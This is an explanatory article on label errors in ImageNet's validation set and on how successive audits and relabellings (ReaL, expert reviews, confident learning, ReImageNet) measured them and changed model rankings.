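ImageNet has 1,000 classes, ten times as many as CIFAR-100, and nobody can keep them all in mind while looking at a picture. Its makers therefore gave crowd workers one class name at a time and asked which pictures contained an object of that class. Several workers usually voted on each picture, so ImageNet is not an example of single-annotator labelling. The votes filtered out careless answers, but they could not reveal that another class fitted a picture better, because workers were not offered the other classes as alternatives.

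### A search term, a question and a vote

The class names come from WordNet, a database of English words that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a husky comes under working dogs, dogs and mammals. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe what they did for each class:

1. They entered the synonyms into several image search engines, in English and in other languages such as Chinese and Spanish. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images for an average class. They expected only about one search result in ten to be right.
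2. They showed workers on Mechanical Turk a set of candidates, along with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and asked whether each image contained the object. Workers were to accept an image even if it was cluttered or showed other things as well.
3. For a random sample of the images, they collected at least ten votes each. From these they estimated how likely an image was to be right after any given mix of yes and no votes.
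4. For every other image, they collected votes until this estimate reached a fixed threshold.

The estimates differed a lot between easy and hard classes:

| Votes so far | Probability that the image is right: "cat" | Probability that the image is right: "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |

With a threshold of 95%, for example, two yes votes would be enough to label an image as a cat, but three would not be enough to label it as a Burmese cat. This is a sensible way to spend a budget because the extra votes go to the classes on which workers disagree. But the probabilities seem to come from the workers' own votes, in which case they only predict whether a larger crowd would accept the image.

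Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, used the same procedure to build the 1,000-class benchmark for an annual competition. They collected new images and divided them at random into a validation set of 50,000 and a test set of 100,000. They kept the test labels secret. The audits below all examined the validation set, on which researchers usually report scores.

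### What the makers' own check measured

Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7% of ImageNet's images were correctly labelled. An independent group had checked images from 80 classes, taken from every level of the mammal and vehicle branches of the hierarchy. Russakovsky and colleagues expected the competition labels to be just as accurate. They checked 1,500 of the test images themselves and found 5 errors, which also gives an accuracy of 99.7%.

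These figures are hard to reconcile with later work. At the error rate of about 12% that Volkov and colleagues found in the validation set, a sample of 1,500 would contain about 180 errors. Sampling chance cannot explain a count of 5. The test images should be no cleaner than the validation images, because the makers divided the images between the two sets at random.

The most likely explanation is that the checkers answered much the same question as the workers, which was whether the image shows the thing its label names. Neither paper mentions that the checkers compared labels with competing classes or knew much about animals. Someone who mistakes a domestic ferret for a black-footed ferret will confirm the wrong label, so the 99.7% mainly shows that other people would give the same answers as the workers.

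The figure also measures only precision, the share of images in a class that belong there. It was not meant to count other objects in the same image.

### Better names and second objects

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff et al., 2020) gives examples of wrong labels that workers accepted when asked a yes-or-no question. One image labelled "quill" shows a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" shows a school bus. Each label is plausible if it is the only one offered. A worker who had seen "feather boa" next to "quill" would probably have chosen "feather boa", but if ten more workers had answered the original question, most would also have accepted "quill".

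Some pairs of classes are practically identical. ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "laptop" and "notebook". Workers could reasonably accept the same image under either name, so its label depended on the search term that found it.

Duplicate images give more direct evidence. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set as exact copies, every one with a different label there. Deng and colleagues had removed duplicates within each class, so the remaining copies probably came from searches for two different classes, and the crowd seems to have approved the same image for both. Both labels may be true, but a model that repeats the label it memorised in training is marked wrong. Leaving these images out makes little difference to a model's overall accuracy.

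Images with several objects are far more common than duplicates. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had several annotators look at each image in part of the validation set, and found that about a fifth of the images contained objects from more than one class. They also identified inherently ambiguous classes. They blame the way the labels were collected for a systematic mismatch between the benchmark and the task it is supposed to represent. According to Luccioni and Crawford's summary of the study in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024), one cause was the instruction to ignore other objects when checking a label. That instruction makes sense for collecting varied examples of a class, as ImageNet's makers were doing, but much less for a test in which a model has to guess which of several objects the label refers to.

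### ReaL: raters choose from models' suggestions

Beyer and colleagues wanted people to compare possible labels side by side, but could not show anyone 1,000 classes at once, so they used models to draw up a shortlist for each image. Each shortlist contained the original label, every model's top prediction, and other classes the models scored highly. With 19 models, the shortlists averaged 13 classes. Five computer-vision experts then labelled 256 images, and the team found six models whose shortlists averaged only 7.4 classes but still included 97.1% of the labels the experts had chosen.

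If every model's prediction matched an image's original label, the team kept the label without showing the image to anyone. This covered 25,111 of the 50,000 images. For each of the rest, five crowd raters judged up to eight classes at a time. They answered "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical method estimated how reliable each rater was and used those estimates to combine the answers.

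The result was a set of 57,553 "reassessed labels", or ReaL, covering 46,837 images. The remaining 3,163 images ended up with no label, and the team dropped them. A model's ReaL accuracy is the share of labelled images on which its first answer is any of the accepted labels:

ReaL accuracy = images where the first answer is an accepted label / 46,837

One image originally labelled "hammer" also has the ReaL labels "screwdriver", "power drill" and "carpenter's kit", so a model that answers "screwdriver" is now marked correct. Another image shows a feather boa but was originally labelled "quill". ReaL accepts only "feather boa" for that image, so "quill" no longer counts as correct.

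The main weakness of ReaL is that raters could not add a class that no model had suggested. The 97.1% figure doesn't show that this problem is small, because the experts also worked from the models' suggestions. It shows how little the team lost by going from 19 models to six, but doesn't account for objects that all 19 had missed. Later models did find such objects. Vasudevan and colleagues used a different set of labels, built from the suggestions of about 70 models. A newer model gave 221 answers that none of those models had given and that therefore counted as mistakes. On 140 of these images, reviewers decided that the new answer was right or that the existing label was wrong.

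The raters probably missed more than the shortlists did. A simple majority vote among them accepted only 71.8% of the labels the experts had chosen. The statistical method did better, but it could not recover a label that nearly all the raters had rejected.

No one reviewed the half of the images on which the models agreed with the original label. The models' agreement is poor evidence for a label if they all learned the same systematic error from the training set. Skipping these images probably also explains why ReaL has relatively few multi-label images. Beyer and colleagues report several valid labels for about 29% of the images they re-annotated, or about 14% of the whole validation set. Volkov and colleagues put the share of multi-label images at 14.9% for ReaL and 21.6% for the labels collected by Tsipras and colleagues. In their own later relabelling, Volkov and colleagues found several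 labels on a third of the images.

### Did newer models really get better?

Beyer and colleagues compared original and ReaL accuracy for a range of models. Each extra point on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. They conclude that some of the recent progress came from fitting the quirks of the labelling procedure.

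A falling slope is not enough to prove this, because better models have fewer errors left to correct. Comparing proportions of errors is fairer. The following error rates come from the accuracies in the same study:

| Model | Errors on original labels | Errors on ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| Noisy Student | 11.6% | 9.5% |

From AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner, to ResNet-152, errors against the original labels fell by 50% and errors against the ReaL labels fell by 59%. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, one of the best models of early 2020, original errors fell by 47% and ReaL errors by only 38%. So the conclusion holds despite this objection, though the newer models also made genuine progress.

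A second experiment suggests how models could score higher without getting better at recognising objects. Most images of desktop computers also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. For images labelled "desktop computer", a model that chose at random among the valid labels would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. ImageNet's makers had collected the training and evaluation images in the same way, so a model could learn what sort of image a search for "desktop computer" tends to return.

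Random choice is a rather low standard, however. Many people would also say "desktop computer" if they had to give such an image one name, and the main object is a sensible answer for a model to give. This defence is weaker because, according to Volkov and colleagues, the original labels often do not name the main object.

The original labels score 90.02% on ReaL and Noisy Student scores 90.55%, so raters accepted the model's answers slightly more often than the labels used to grade them. Beyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the original labels may be nearing the end of their usefulness, but they think ImageNet remains a good benchmark with the new labels. In a follow-up test, they found that ReaL had removed more than half of the labelling mistakes but had not clearly improved the labels for classes that non-experts struggle to tell apart, such as similar species.

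Many researchers now report ReaL accuracy alongside the original score. Luccioni and Crawford point out that some leaderboards list results on several versions of ImageNet together, which makes models harder to compare.

### Five reviewers and 676 mistakes

By 2022 the best models made so few apparent mistakes that a small team could look at all of them. Vasudevan and colleagues started from another team's labels for 20,000 of the validation images. To make those labels, three experts had judged the suggestions of about 70 models. Measured against them, ViT-3B, a model with three billion parameters, was 96.3% accurate and made 676 apparent mistakes.

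Five reviewers examined the mistakes, starting with the 221 answers that no earlier model had given. They could see the class's other validation images and search the web. When they disagreed, the minority argued its case before a final vote. These discussions changed a fair number of outcomes, because one reviewer would notice something the other four had missed. In one image, the model had called an ordinary-looking yellow car a taxi. The team recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, and found photographs of taxis there with the same car model and style of number plate. Reviewers voting quickly and independently might well have marked the model's answer wrong.

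About 44% of the 676 answers were correct, unclear, or marked against a faulty label. Accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. The reviewers judged about 40% of the remaining mistakes to be major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knew the classes. For example, the model called some pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

Vasudevan and colleagues then tried a second model, which gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed. Of these, 46% were correct or involved faulty labels. Their earlier review had therefore not settled the labels, and they recommend reviewing mistakes regularly as part of maintaining a benchmark.

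This kind of review favours the models it examines. Reviewers see an image only when the model disagrees with its label, so they can add points to the model's score but never remove those it got by repeating a wrong label. A model whose new answers nobody has reviewed gets no such benefit. A ranking is fair only if reviewers check every model's new answers, and even then the repeated errors remain. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not review images for which every model they evaluated gave the same wrong answer as the label.

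Their conclusion and that of Beyer and colleagues can both be true, although one team says that the original labels make models look worse than they are and the other that they exaggerate recent progress. In the table above, Noisy Student makes fewer errors on ReaL than on the original labels, so the original labels understate its ability. They also overstate its improvement over ResNet-152, which is 10.1 points on the original labels and 5.8 on ReaL.

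### What wildlife specialists found

None of these teams consisted of zoologists, although 27% of ImageNet's images are supposed to show wild animals. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists with at least graduate-level training to check the 13,450 validation images in the 269 wildlife classes. Two or three specialists independently reviewed most images, but some bird images had only one reviewer. Majority vote decided each case, and ties counted in favour of the existing label. The work cost almost $10,000. That is about 74 cents per image, roughly twice the price of fifty votes in CIFAR-10H.

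The specialists found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles, and in 16 classes at least half the images were wrong. Most of the errors have recognisable causes:

- Only one or two of the 50 images labelled "black-footed ferret" show that species, which is endangered and seldom photographed. Nearly all the others show domestic ferrets, often indoors.
- "Kit fox" is a species, but "kit" is also a word for any young fox. Young foxes of other species account for the errors in this class, which make up 92% of its images.
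- "Leaf beetle" is the name of a family of beetles. Just over half the images are wrong, and most of those show other beetles sitting on leaves. Many are ladybugs, which have their own ImageNet class.
- "Goldfinch" refers to the European species, but 90% of the images are wrong, mostly because they show American goldfinches.

In each case the search term probably returned photographs of the wrong animals, and the wording of the question then encouraged workers to approve them. A worker shown a small beetle on a leaf and asked whether it is a leaf beetle has good reason to say yes. Luccioni and Rolnick point out that the photographer may already have made the same mistake in the caption that the search engine relied on. The class that contains the sidewinder photograph has the same problem, and 60% of its images do not show horned vipers.

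Russakovsky and colleagues had made sure that none of the 1,000 classes was a subcategory of another in WordNet, but WordNet's hierarchy does not always agree with biology. The specialists found that 11.9% of the wildlife classes overlapped. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, and for tuskers and African elephants, although most tuskers are African elephants.

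These findings also cast doubt on one part of ReaL. Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth rater for animal images, reasoning that it drew indirectly on expert websites. This was probably reasonable for cranes or jays, but for black-footed ferrets it gave an extra vote to a label that is almost always wrong. Later teams have been more cautious. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which relabelled part of ImageNet, left out most wildlife classes because earlier work had found them extremely hard to annotate.

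Luccioni and Rolnick are more pessimistic about ImageNet than the other auditors. They doubt that it can show which model is best when the margins are so small, and they do not think relabelling would be enough. Many of the wrongly labelled animals belong to species that have no ImageNet class, so fixing the dataset would mean replacing images, in some classes nearly all of them.

Vasudevan and colleagues reached a very different result for animals. On a sample of 1,000 images, ViT-3B scored 97.4% on animals and other organisms, and the best human labeller scored 95.4%. On objects, the human scored 99.0% and the model 98.1%. But when the researchers were unsure what a class included, they relied heavily on its validation images, even where these conflicted with their own idea of the class. By that standard, "black-footed ferret" is arguably the right answer for a domestic ferret, because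 the class mostly contains domestic ferrets, although the specialists would call it an error.

Their standard works for comparing models trained on ImageNet, which have all learned the same odd use of the name. But it is a poor test of whether a model can identify species, and it penalizes models that learned what a black-footed ferret is elsewhere.

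## Ten test sets: finding wrong labels by algorithm

The wildlife specialists looked at every image in 269 classes, about a quarter of ImageNet's validation set, which cost almost $10,000. Northcutt and colleagues paid crowd workers $1,623 to cover ten test sets. This was possible because an algorithm first picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, and the workers looked only at those. Six of the sets contain images, three contain text and one contains sound clips.

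### How confident learning picks its suspects

The algorithm is called confident learning, and Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) assembled it from earlier ideas. It needs the existing labels and, for every image, a probability for each class, which can come from any classifier that produces them.

1. Compute the probabilities out of sample, which means with a model that has not trained on the labels in question. A model that has seen a wrong label may simply have memorised it. The usual solution is to split the data into, say, four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and rotate. For ImageNet, the audit used a published network, ResNet-50, that had learned from the separate training set.
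2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class on images carrying that label.
3. Build a count matrix, with a row for each given label and a column for each likely label. An image's likely label is the class whose probability reaches its threshold. If several classes qualify, the most probable one counts, and if none does, the image stays out of the matrix.
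4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of images with that label. The counts off the diagonal, where the given and likely labels differ, then add up to the estimated number of errors.
5. Rank all the images by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Starting from the lowest margin, flag as many images as the estimate in step 4.

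Here is an invented example with ten images and two classes:

| Image | Given label | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Likely label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | 0.60 |
| B | cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | cat | 0.40 |
| C | cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | cat | 0.20 |
| D | cat | 0.45 | 0.55 | none | −0.10 |
| E | cat | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog | −0.90 |
| F | dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog | 0.90 |
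| G | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | 0.80 |
| H | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog | 0.80 |
| I | dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog | 0.70 |
| J | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | cat | −0.20 |

The threshold for "cat" is the average of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.52. The threshold for "dog" is 0.80. Three of the images labelled "cat" count as cats and one counts as a dog. One of the images labelled "dog" counts as a cat and four count as dogs. Only four of the five images labelled "cat" are counted, so the algorithm scales the counts of 3 and 1 to 3.75 and 1.25. The estimated number of errors is 1.25 + 1 = 2.25, so the algorithm flags the two images with the lowest margins, E and J.

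The class thresholds correct for a model's bias towards some classes. This model gives "dog" an average probability of 80% on images labelled "dog", so 55% is weak evidence that D shows a dog. A simpler rule that flagged every image on which the model's top answer differs from the label would flag D.

A large count off the diagonal of the count matrix can also indicate a badly defined class. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet's training set were labelled "projectile", a broader class.

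### When the algorithm misses errors

*Confident Learning* proves that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a mislabelling depends only on the true class, not on the picture. Another is, roughly, that each predicted probability falls on the correct side of its threshold, however inaccurate it is otherwise.

Jakubik, Voessing and colleagues object that a network's output probabilities do not accurately reflect its uncertainty, so detecting label errors requires better measures. The thresholds partly correct for this, since a model that is overconfident about a whole class also raises that class's threshold. They don't help when the model is badly wrong about a particular image. In the audit, the algorithm wrongly flagged a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from an aeroplane's cockpit.

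The condition on mislabelling is harder to defend. The CIFAR-10 crowd workers made different mistakes on different groups of similar-looking images within a class. If ImageNet's training images of "black-footed ferrets" mostly show domestic ferrets, as its validation images do, a network will learn to give the wrong label a high probability, and the algorithm will have no basis for flagging it. Confident learning is therefore better at finding slips, which have no pattern for the model to learn, than at finding the systematic errors that distort scores most.

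*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that even on CIFAR-10, the label errors that confident learning found did not match well with those that people recognised.

### What five workers confirmed

Five workers on Mechanical Turk judged each flagged item independently. For images, they saw the picture next to clear examples of the given class and the class the model predicted instead, in random order. They could choose either label, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted the item as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label alone.

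At $7.20 an hour and about five seconds per judgement, five judgements of an image cost roughly five cents. Checking the 5,440 suspect images in ImageNet's validation set would therefore cost about $270, compared with $2,500 for all 50,000.

| Image set | Images | Flagged | Confirmed as errors | Share of checked suspects confirmed | Error rate of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
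| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 75% | 10.12% (estimated) |

Across all ten sets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items on average, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. An earlier version of the audit gives 54% and 3.4%. Most of the difference in the error rate comes from Caltech-256, where Northcutt and colleagues had at first checked only 400 of the flagged items.

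The 51% is an unweighted average of ten very different rates, and the text and audio sets raise it. For the six image sets alone the average is about 35%, so most flags on a typical image set were false alarms. That is still acceptable for a filter. On CIFAR-10 the workers found 54 errors by checking only 275 images, while a random sample of that size would probably have contained one or two of them.

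"Error" here covers more than labels that most workers rejected. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, most workers preferred the model's label for 1,428 and chose neither label for 293. For another 597, the majority said that both labels applied, so the given label was correct but incomplete. The remaining 598 had no majority for any answer. Counting only the images on which most workers rejected the given label lowers ImageNet's confirmed error rate from 5.8% to 3.4%. The same rule leaves 22 of the 54 errors in CIFAR-10. Most of the others are images on which the workers could not agree, as we might expect with such small pictures.

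### Errors among the images nobody flagged

These rates are lower bounds because the workers never saw the images the algorithm hadn't flagged. To find out how many errors this missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images: one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. At least two experts judged each image, looking up unfamiliar classes and spending 67 seconds on average. They agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest by discussion.

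| | Suggested label correct | Both labels correct | Neither correct | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged images, workers' verdict | 24.7% | 11.1% | 6.4% | 42.2% |
| Flagged images, experts' verdict | 17.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 41.4% |
| Unflagged images, experts' verdict | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 16.0% |

A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to be an error as an unflagged one, but there were eight times as many unflagged images, so most of the errors were among them. The unflagged images made up 89% of the validation set, and an error rate of 16% among them comes to about 14% of the whole set. Adding the 6% already found gives a total of about 20%, the figure that *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites for the audit. By this estimate, reviewing only the flagged images found about three in ten of the errors.

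The 20% is higher than the figure of about 12% from the full relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, but the two studies count different things. In more than half of the errors among the unflagged images, both labels were correct. Without these, the experts' verdicts imply that about 9% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. This is probably a little low, because taking one flagged image per class underweights the classes with many suspects. (The workers confirmed 42% of the flagged images in this sample but 54% of all flagged images.) The remaining gap is small, so the two studies broadly agree.

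Using many models would produce a list of flagged images with a higher proportion of wrong labels. Guo ranked ImageNet's validation images by the average confidence of 66 classifiers in the given label. Among the lowest-ranked 4% or so, 58% of the labels were wrong by the standard of Volkov's team, but these were only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. To remove obvious mistakes with little effort, a benchmark builder should start with flagged images, but measuring the error rate also requires checking a random sample.

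### Two different rankings

Northcutt and colleagues then tested whether the errors affect which model looks best. In ImageNet, they corrected a label where the workers had agreed on a new one and removed the image where they had not. They then compared 34 trained networks, which ranked essentially the same on the corrected test set as on the original.

The result was very different when they scored the models only on the 1,428 images whose labels they had corrected:

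| Model | Accuracy on the 1,428 images, original labels | Accuracy on the 1,428 images, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.6% (1st) | 66.3% (29th) |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9% (9th) | 66.8% (28th) |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% (20th) | 73.7% (2nd) |
| AlexNet | 11.1% (31st) | 59.0% (34th) |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% (34th) | 82.4% (1st) |

On the images whose labels were corrected, NASNet-large fell from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large networks have more capacity to learn the patterns in wrong labels, and so repeat them more often. The corrected label was among NASNet-large's five most probable answers on 96.6% of these images, so it could usually recognise the object, but it put another label first more often than ResNet-18 did.

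These images make up only 2.9% of the corrected test set, so they hardly affect the overall ranking. To simulate noisier data, Northcutt and colleagues randomly discarded images with undisputed labels, which increased the share of relabelled ones, and recalculated each model's score as a weighted average. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 when the share reaches 9%, which requires discarding about 69% of the other images. They describe the rise from 2.9% to 9% as "just 6%", but it is six percentage points and makes the relabelled images three times as common.

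The 9% figure is also hard to reproduce from the scores in the table. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the relabelled images. If those are 9% of the test set, that lead offsets a deficit of only 0.9 points on the rest. But in ordinary ImageNet tests, PyTorch's ResNet-50 beats its ResNet-18 by about six points, which would put the crossover at around 40%. The Keras version does not explain the figure either, since its lead on the other images would have to be just 1.5 points. The order can reverse, but probably only in much noisier data than the audit suggests.

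For CIFAR-10, the audit reports a similar reversal between two networks, VGG-11 and VGG-19, when the share of relabelled images rises by five percentage points. Such images make up less than 0.2% of that test set, so their share would have to grow nearly thirtyfold. There are only 18 of them, too few to support a ranking of 13 models, because each one changes a model's score on this subset by 5.6 points.

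### Did the choice of images favour the small models?

An ImageNet image entered the group of 1,428 only if the flagging network marked its label as suspect and most workers then accepted the network's prediction. On these images, the flagging network would therefore score 0% on the original labels and 100% on the corrected ones, whatever its overall accuracy. Any model whose predictions tend to match the flagging network's shares some of this advantage.

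Suppose a test set has 1,000 wrong labels, and the flagging network predicts the true class for 400 of those images. Two other models each predict the true class for 400 of the 1,000, so they are equally good. One resembles the flagging network and is right on 320 of the network's 400 images, while the other is right on 240. If we score them only on the network's 400 images, the first model appears more accurate, at 80% against 60%.

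The audit's scores show signs of such an effect. Seven network designs appear in both a PyTorch and a Keras version, and in six the PyTorch version scores higher on the corrected labels. The two versions of ResNet-50 are 6.9 points and 26 places apart, although they have the same capacity. The Keras version beats NASNet-large by only half a point, or seven images. Capacity also doesn't explain why ResNet-18 is 8.7 points ahead of the next model, a larger gap than between 2nd and 30th place. Similarity to the flagging network, in training or in how the software prepares images, could explain both results, though the scores alone can't prove it.

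The workers' verdicts may have added to the bias. On the flagged images that both groups reviewed, workers chose the network's suggestion 24.7% of the time and experts 17.7%. One picture labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a scorpion, but the workers accepted the suggestion "scorpion". Mistakes like this raise the scores of models that agree with the flagging network. They probably don't account for most of the reversal. NASNet-large trailed ResNet-18 by 16.1 points on the corrected labels and led it by 13.1 on the original ones, so most of its deficit comes from giving the original label more often, and the experts were about as likely as the workers to find fault with that label.

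Northcutt and colleagues mention noise in the training labels, repeated tuning on the validation set, and the mismatch between corrected test labels and uncorrected training labels as possible explanations, but leave the question open. They do not mention the choice of images. They repeated the ImageNet comparison with stricter rules, keeping only the 960 images on which at least four workers agreed on the new label, and then only the 468 on which all five did. Models that did better on the original labels still tended to do worse on the corrected ones. This is good evidence against careless workers as the explanation, but it does not address selection, because the same network had proposed every image and every new label.

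They also argue that their results, if anything, favour large models, because the algorithm missed many errors. This assumes that models behave the same way on the missed errors as on those it found. The experts preferred the suggested label on 3.2% of the unflagged images, which implies about 1,400 more correctable images in the validation set, roughly as many as in the group on which ResNet-18 came first. The flagging network had not strongly rejected the labels of these images, so models that resemble it may well have no advantage on them.

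The milder claim that some of the progress on ImageNet came from learning its labelling habits has better support. Beyer and colleagues found smaller gains for newer models on labels covering nearly the whole validation set, although those models still came out ahead. The audit's advice to correct test labels before choosing a model is sound for the same reason. Its suggestion that simpler models may be better for noisy data needs a comparison on mislabelled images that no single model helped to select.

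## ReImageNet: relabelling ImageNet in repeated passes

The audit of ten test sets compared models on images that one network had helped to select. Relabelling a whole test set avoids this selection. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and their new labels, ReImageNet, appeared in August 2026. They concluded that nobody can label a dataset of this size reliably in one pass.

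Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, compared several earlier relabellings and found that they often disagreed. 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies' labels were identical for only 33% of the whole set, so they agreed on at most 58% of the images they shared. The studies used different methods and interpreted the class definitions differently. For example, WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as "a cat having a striped coat", but the images in that class show tabby cats, small South American wild cats and tigers. Annotators can't label these images consistently until they agree on what the class means.

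### Seven annotators and 97 groups of classes

The team recruited seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, and trained them in-house. None was hired as a subject expert, though some knew a lot about dogs, cars or geology. They studied ImageNet's known problems, practised on classes chosen for their difficulty, and started real work only once the researchers were satisfied with their practice labels. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project and had to understand machine learning well enough to judge how renaming a class would affect how models were scored.

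The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that no annotator had to remember them all. The median group had seven classes, and the largest, birds, had 59. Annotators therefore saw easily confused classes together, which ImageNet's original workers never did. Where possible, the team assigned annotators subjects they already knew.

Before labelling a group, an annotator looked through the images in each class, consulted sources such as Wikipedia and iNaturalist (a website with expert-verified wildlife photographs), and wrote a definition in a shared table. The definition had to fit the images, even if it differed from WordNet's. For example, the class "ear, spike" is supposed to mean an ear of grain, but nearly all its images show corn. The team settled unclear cases in a group chat that included the researchers.

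The annotator then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more classes. One model proposed up to five boxes, and another listed its 20 most likely classes with example pictures. Annotators could ignore both. They could also mark an object "Not sure", or mark the whole image as containing no ImageNet class if they were certain.

Several annotators occasionally received the same two or three classes as a control set. They weren't told it was a test, but sometimes found out by talking to each other. Anyone whose labels weren't good enough got feedback and went over them again. Volkov and colleagues give no agreement rate for these sets, so we can't compare the team's consistency with that of ADE20K's annotator. They also don't describe an independent second label for images outside the control sets, so the first pass seems to have been mostly single-annotator labelling, with much better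 preparation and supervision than usual.

### Rules that changed during the work

Cases that the guidelines did not cover kept coming up in the group chat and the control sets, even though the researchers had expected their earlier analysis of ImageNet to be enough to write reliable guidelines in advance.

The biggest change was in which objects annotators labelled. At first, they were supposed to label every visible object. By zooming in on a picture of a balloon, they could find a minivan and even its wheel, which has its own ImageNet class. A picture of a fountain contained a tiny T-shirt and a sock. Whether such objects were labelled depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team limited the task to objects that stand out when a person first sees the image.

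In many classes, the team also had to decide whether to label renditions and reflections, such as a toy gun or a face in a mirror. They labelled these objects and marked them as renditions or reflections in a note, so researchers can include or exclude them. ADE20K's annotator seems to have left reflections out, and people using the labels cannot see that choice. The ReImageNet team added another note for objects that people can identify only by reading text in the picture. A note for crowds let annotators draw a single box around five or more objects of the same class.

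A small pilot study would probably have raised the questions about toys and mirrors. Unless it covered all 1,000 classes, though, it would have missed many problems that affect a single class, such as the one with "ear, spike". Each rule change also made some finished labels out of date, so even an annotator who never made a mistake would have had to revisit the early images.

### Checking the annotators' corrections

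A trial on part of the dataset gave the team another reason for a second pass. By March 2026 they had relabelled 31,250 images in 625 classes, leaving out most of the wildlife. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* describes how annotators reviewed the images whose original label had been rejected in the first pass. Of these, 1,894 had one new label and 1,078 had several. For each image, the reviewer saw four answers in random order, without being told their sources: the original label, the first-pass labels, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2, two vision-language models, which handle images and text together.

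The published breakdown covers only images on which GPT-4o had given a valid answer that differed from the first-pass labels. The percentages below follow from the totals in the study:

| Reviewer's decision | One first-pass label (about 990 images) | Several first-pass labels (about 530 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the first-pass labels with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |
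| Combined GPT-4o's answer with the first-pass labels | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept first-pass labels without adding GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |

The first two rows together show that reviewers found the trained annotators' corrections completely wrong on 50.6% of the single-label images on which GPT-4o disagreed, or about 500 images. This follows the chart's caption, which limits the percentage to those images (52.3% of the 1,894). The study's appendix instead presents it as a share of all 1,894.

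The rate is weak evidence about the other images, because the images it covers were selected for being doubtful. An image counted only if the annotator had rejected the original label and given a single new one, and GPT-4o had then disagreed with the annotator. Only about 3% of the 31,250 images met all three conditions, and the roughly 500 wrong corrections are 1.6% of the total. The trial did not review the 26,933 images whose original label the first pass had kept. The annotators were probably right far more often on those, but some of the labels may still be wrong, so 1.6% isn't the first pass's overall error rate either.

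The reviewers came from the same team and saw GPT-4o's suggestion when they chose their answers, so their decisions are not an independent standard of truth. Volkov and colleagues conclude from the trial that people and models working together do better than either alone. That is plausible, but the trial shows only that people often change a label when they see an alternative. Testing their conclusion would require comparing the final labels with those of experts who had not seen any suggestions.

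In the second pass over the full dataset, annotators revisit their images with the finished rules, on-screen class definitions and suggestions from newer models. This pass was still under way in August 2026, though Volkov and colleagues expected only minor changes.

### About 6,000 wrong labels

The August labels divide the validation set as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
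|---|---|---|
| One class, same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes, not including the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

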